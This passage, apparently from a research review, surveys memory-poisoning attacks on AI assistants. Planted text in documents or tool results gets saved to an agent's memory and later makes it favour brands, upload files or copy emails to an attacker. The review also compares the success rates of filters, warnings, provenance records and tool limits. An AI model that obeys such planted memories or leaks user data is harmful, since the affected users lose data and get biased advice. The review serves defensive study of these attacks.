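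The survey is less reliable as a measure of trends. The authors chose prominent cases, so the growing number of complex attacks may partly reflect what researchers decided to study and publish. The totals for attacks with four or more stages also conflict, with 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction, and 22 from adding up the breakdown by period.

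## How often planted memories take effect, and which defences help

A planted memory affects a later session only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in that session and then acts on it. The overall success rate is the product of three rates:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, given saved) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

*Hidden in Memory*, published by Sidharth Pulipaka and colleagues in May 2026, measured how often planted memories are saved, retrieved and acted on. In one set of 100 trials, a document contained text meant to plant a memory that would later make an agent do something harmful. The user then gave the agent a related task in a new session. GPT-5.5 saved the memory in 79 trials, the memory software retrieved it in 78 of those (98.7%), and the agent acted on it in 65 of those 78 (83.3%).

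### Results on six models

The study used 700 pairs, each with a document and a memory that an attacker might want to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how the assistant talked to the user, for instance by making it favour a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to make an agent take an action, such as uploading files to the attacker's server. The planted text followed a reusable template, so an attacker would not have to tailor it to each document.

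When the models controlled their own memory tools, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the conversational memories and 91.5% of the agent-action memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%. The 6.5% figure is 13 of 200 trials. The paper's text gives 15, which matches a separate count of trials in which at least one of several templates worked. These figures measure whether memories were saved, not whether attacks were completed.

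The researchers then tested 400 of the attacker's goals in new sessions, without the original document. Half the sessions were on a subject related to the planted memory. In related agent tasks, the memory software retrieved the planted memory 94–98% of the time, and the agents acted on it in 60–89% of those cases. In unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate fell to 13–18% and the rate of acting on a retrieved memory fell to 6–17%. The paper's introduction describes 60–89% as a retrieval rate, but the results tables support the abstract, which describes it as the rate of acting on a retrieved memory.

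The end-to-end analysis covers five of the six models. In related sessions, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of conversational trials and 3.0–66.0% of agent trials, where Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate. In unrelated sessions, it succeeded in at most 1% of conversational trials and 5% of agent trials. Loading every memory into the context window, instead of having a model select the relevant ones, raised the highest rate for unrelated agent tasks to 11%.

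These end-to-end figures are more informative than the separate rates for each step, because the separate rates include memories that the attack might never have planted in the model being tested. To test the later steps on equal numbers of memories, the researchers asked each model directly to save the attacker's goals. If a model refused, they used a version that another model had saved. Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of this standard set in related agent tasks, but on all three of the memories that the attack planted. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a model may be more likely to follow the memories that it does not refuse to save.

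The end-to-end analysis avoids this problem by following the memories that the attack wrote. It also found a lower rate of successful writes than the main results (82% compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5's agent goals), so combining rates from the two would be wrong.

The surrounding software also affects how often a model saves planted memories. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the real ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the memory in 24 cases. This shows that the attacks work on real products, but 24 out of 25 is not a general success rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their own tests.

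### Memory systems over many sessions

*Hidden in Memory* tested one later session at a time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) followed planted instructions through as many as 60 sessions. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. One tool result in each sequence contains the payload, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks.

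The comparison covers five open-source memory systems. After each session, the software gives the memory system a record of what happened, including tool results, so the agent does not have to decide to save anything. The table shows results for the 93 sequences that stay within one type of task, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Another model had improved the refined payloads through repeated trials. The last three columns are percentages of all later tasks.

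| Memory system | Payload saved | Payload retrieved | Attacker's goal achieved | Goal achieved with refined payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Mem0 saved the payload least often, possibly because it extracts facts from each session and discards the rest. Graphiti almost always saved it but retrieved it much less often. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the exact text, but its search returned short facts that left the instruction out.

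In MemoryDojo, agents that had retrieved the unrefined payload carried out the attacker's goal in 14–24% of tasks, compared with 60–89% in *Hidden in Memory*. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this gap, since MemoryDojo's later tasks were not written to match the planted instruction.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish between an original entry that survives and copies that the memory system writes later. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the memory system may save a record of this as a new entry. The paper calls survival of the original "persistence" and copying "propagation", but both count as persistence in this report. Copies were present in 18–40% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text when payloads were unrefined, and in 37–63% when they were refined. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave the instruction in place.

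The attack was weaker when the assistant's memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The attacker then achieved their goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But a low rate per task can still affect many users over time. With Memora, at least one later task went wrong in 45.2% of these sequences of tasks.

The agent's design also affects how often planted memories take effect. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* compared OpenClaw with another agent, Hermes, using the same language model for both. Hermes saved the planted text in 66.7% of tests on average, and 64.7% of the saved entries influenced a later session. The figures for OpenClaw were 34.3% and 17.4%. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry.

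### Do assistants always obey stored instructions?

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested a planted-memory attack on 29 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent read a planted document containing a rule to copy outgoing emails to the attacker's address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked it to draft a project email. Seven models sent an email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. These October 2026 results replaced earlier ones after Leong found a bug that had made the attack look weaker.

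In 40 runs each, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the attacker's address but never sent anything to it. This doesn't show that they resisted the attack, because they sent almost no emails at all, as the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6.

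Models therefore don't always obey stored instructions, but a test can only show resistance if it gives the model a reason to act. The wording of the stored note also seems to matter. Among the GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku runs in this follow-up, 11 of the 17 with a plain forwarding instruction in memory leaked the email. In the other 23, the notes contained a warning, asked for verification or left out the address, and none of those runs leaked the email.

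Counting calls to the memory tool can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Luna called the tool in all ten runs of the main test but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Sonnet 5 stored the address twice, both times inside a security warning.

### Filters and warnings

Since the three rates multiply, halving any one halves the overall rate if the others stay the same. Brodt and colleagues argue for defences at every stage of an attack, not only against the initial injection.

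Input filters try to remove planted text before the assistant reads it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four, and the best caught 67.7% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. That filter caught 84% of attacks with recognizable signs like explicit commands, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information, such as a notice that staff should re-enter their Wi-Fi passwords at a certain address. A filter that looks for suspicious wording has little to detect in a plausible false statement, and content screening in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) refused none of 360 false memories.

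Stronger models are better at recognizing planted instructions. Leong's tests used the same malicious document every time. Two small models never flagged it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it all 50 times, with no false alarms. The best scanner in *Hidden in Memory* caught at least 99.9% of attacks built from 20 templates. Neither test shows how the filters would perform against an attacker who adapted the text to avoid them.

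Warnings to the model are easy to add, but their effectiveness varies. In *Hidden in Memory*, a simple warning in the system prompt reduced GPT-5.5's rate of saving conversational memories only from 99.8% to 94.6%. An automatically optimized warning cut the rate to 1.2%, but it rose to 15.2% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. On Kimi K2.6, the same adaptation raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

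Marking the document as untrusted and adding the simple warning kept both models below 4%, even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved more than half of the planted memories. The two system-prompt warnings did little harm to normal use, since the models still saved something in response to 839 of 840 direct requests.

Warnings can also apply when the assistant reads its memory. Leong warned two models not to follow email rules found in memory. GPT-5.1 followed the warning in all 50 runs, but GPT-4.1 mini did not follow it in any of its 50.

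### User approval

Rehberger recommended asking the user before saving a memory, but none of the defence tests above included this measure. There is some evidence that a routine "yes" may be a poor form of approval. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested delayed triggers like the one in Rehberger's Gemini attack, where such a reply sets off the planted instruction. OpenClaw saved the memory in 67.9% of these tests, compared with 18.3% when the text contained a direct instruction to save it.

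A reply in the chat is therefore poor evidence of approval. A separate confirmation prompt showing the exact note and its source would make accidental approval less likely, but the user would still have to judge the note. Leong's planted document looked like a company compliance policy, and a busy employee might well approve it.

### Records of where a memory came from

Software can also record each memory's source and give less weight to memories from untrusted material. This could work against plausible false facts because it does not depend on their wording. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested small models and found that adding a memory's origin to its score cut the attack's success rate from about 80% to zero. When the attacker could forge the origin, the rate rose to as much as 30%.

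Some defences rank memories partly by origin, but the weight given to origin is hard to set. In *Utility Under Attack*, one such defence had no detectable effect at its default setting. A corrected setting was so strong that an untrusted memory could hardly ever outrank a moderately relevant trusted one. That setting would also hide useful information that came from web pages and emails.

The record of a memory's origin must also survive rewriting, since a summary can make a stranger's claim look like the assistant's own note. The design in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the platform's records of origin, rather than the summary's wording, to decide whether a memory may authorize a risky action. *MemLineage* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each entry and records which earlier entries that entry came from, with each operation taking less than a millisecond.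 These records could help software trace the copies that MemoryDojo found.

Memory defences appear to add only modest overhead. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them, including a check on origin, with no attack present. Together they used 4.5% more tokens, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy. But one defence, which used a model to screen retrieved memories, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 of these decisions, the memory's content gave good reason to withhold it in only two.

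### Limits on tools and outgoing requests

Another approach is to let the model read planted text but restrict what it can do afterwards. Leong tested a blunt version by removing the tool that reads stored memories. This stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models, but other models bypassed the restriction by searching for the original document. GPT-5.1 still leaked the email in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong also removed document search, it leaked nothing in 285 runs. The restriction has to cover every route to the planted text, and removing the memory tool also loses much of the benefit of having a memory.

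Rehberger proposes a narrower defence, which is to disable automatic tools only after untrusted text enters the conversation. Memory complicates this because, in a later session, the software would need a reliable record of a saved note's origin to apply the limit.

Restrictions on outgoing requests act last, when the assistant tries to contact the attacker. Leong tested a related filter that removed email addresses from recalled memories unless the user had mentioned them in the current message. The filter cut the leak rate from 100% to zero on three models, though Leong describes it as a prototype that an attacker could evade.

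Blocking unknown destinations would address data theft, a common kind of harm. In *Hidden in Memory*, every model acted on memories about stealing data more often than on any other kind of agent-action memory. But, as with OpenAI's fix to the ChatGPT macOS app, the planted memory would remain. It could still bias advice or make an agent alter a company's records, because neither requires contact with the attacker.

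### How newer models perform

AI companies now publish some of their own results on prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks, as of August 2026, of 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6, which was the most resistant model in *Hidden in Memory*. Both companies have since released newer models.

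Average success rates can hide large differences between settings. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Repeated attempts matter more when an assistant has a memory, because one success can affect many later sessions.

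None of these company figures separately measures whether planted text reached memory and changed a later session, so a low rate doesn't rule that out. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate in OpenAI's tests and never stored the attacker's address in Leong's. But in MemoryDojo, which also used Luna as the agent, unrefined payloads achieved the attacker's goal at least once after the first session in 14.5–45.7% of sequences, depending on the memory system.

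Memory does not explain the whole difference, since those payloads also succeeded immediately in 21–25% of sequences, far above OpenAI's average. But a model's tendency not to save suspicious instructions gives less protection when the software around it automatically saves a record of every session.
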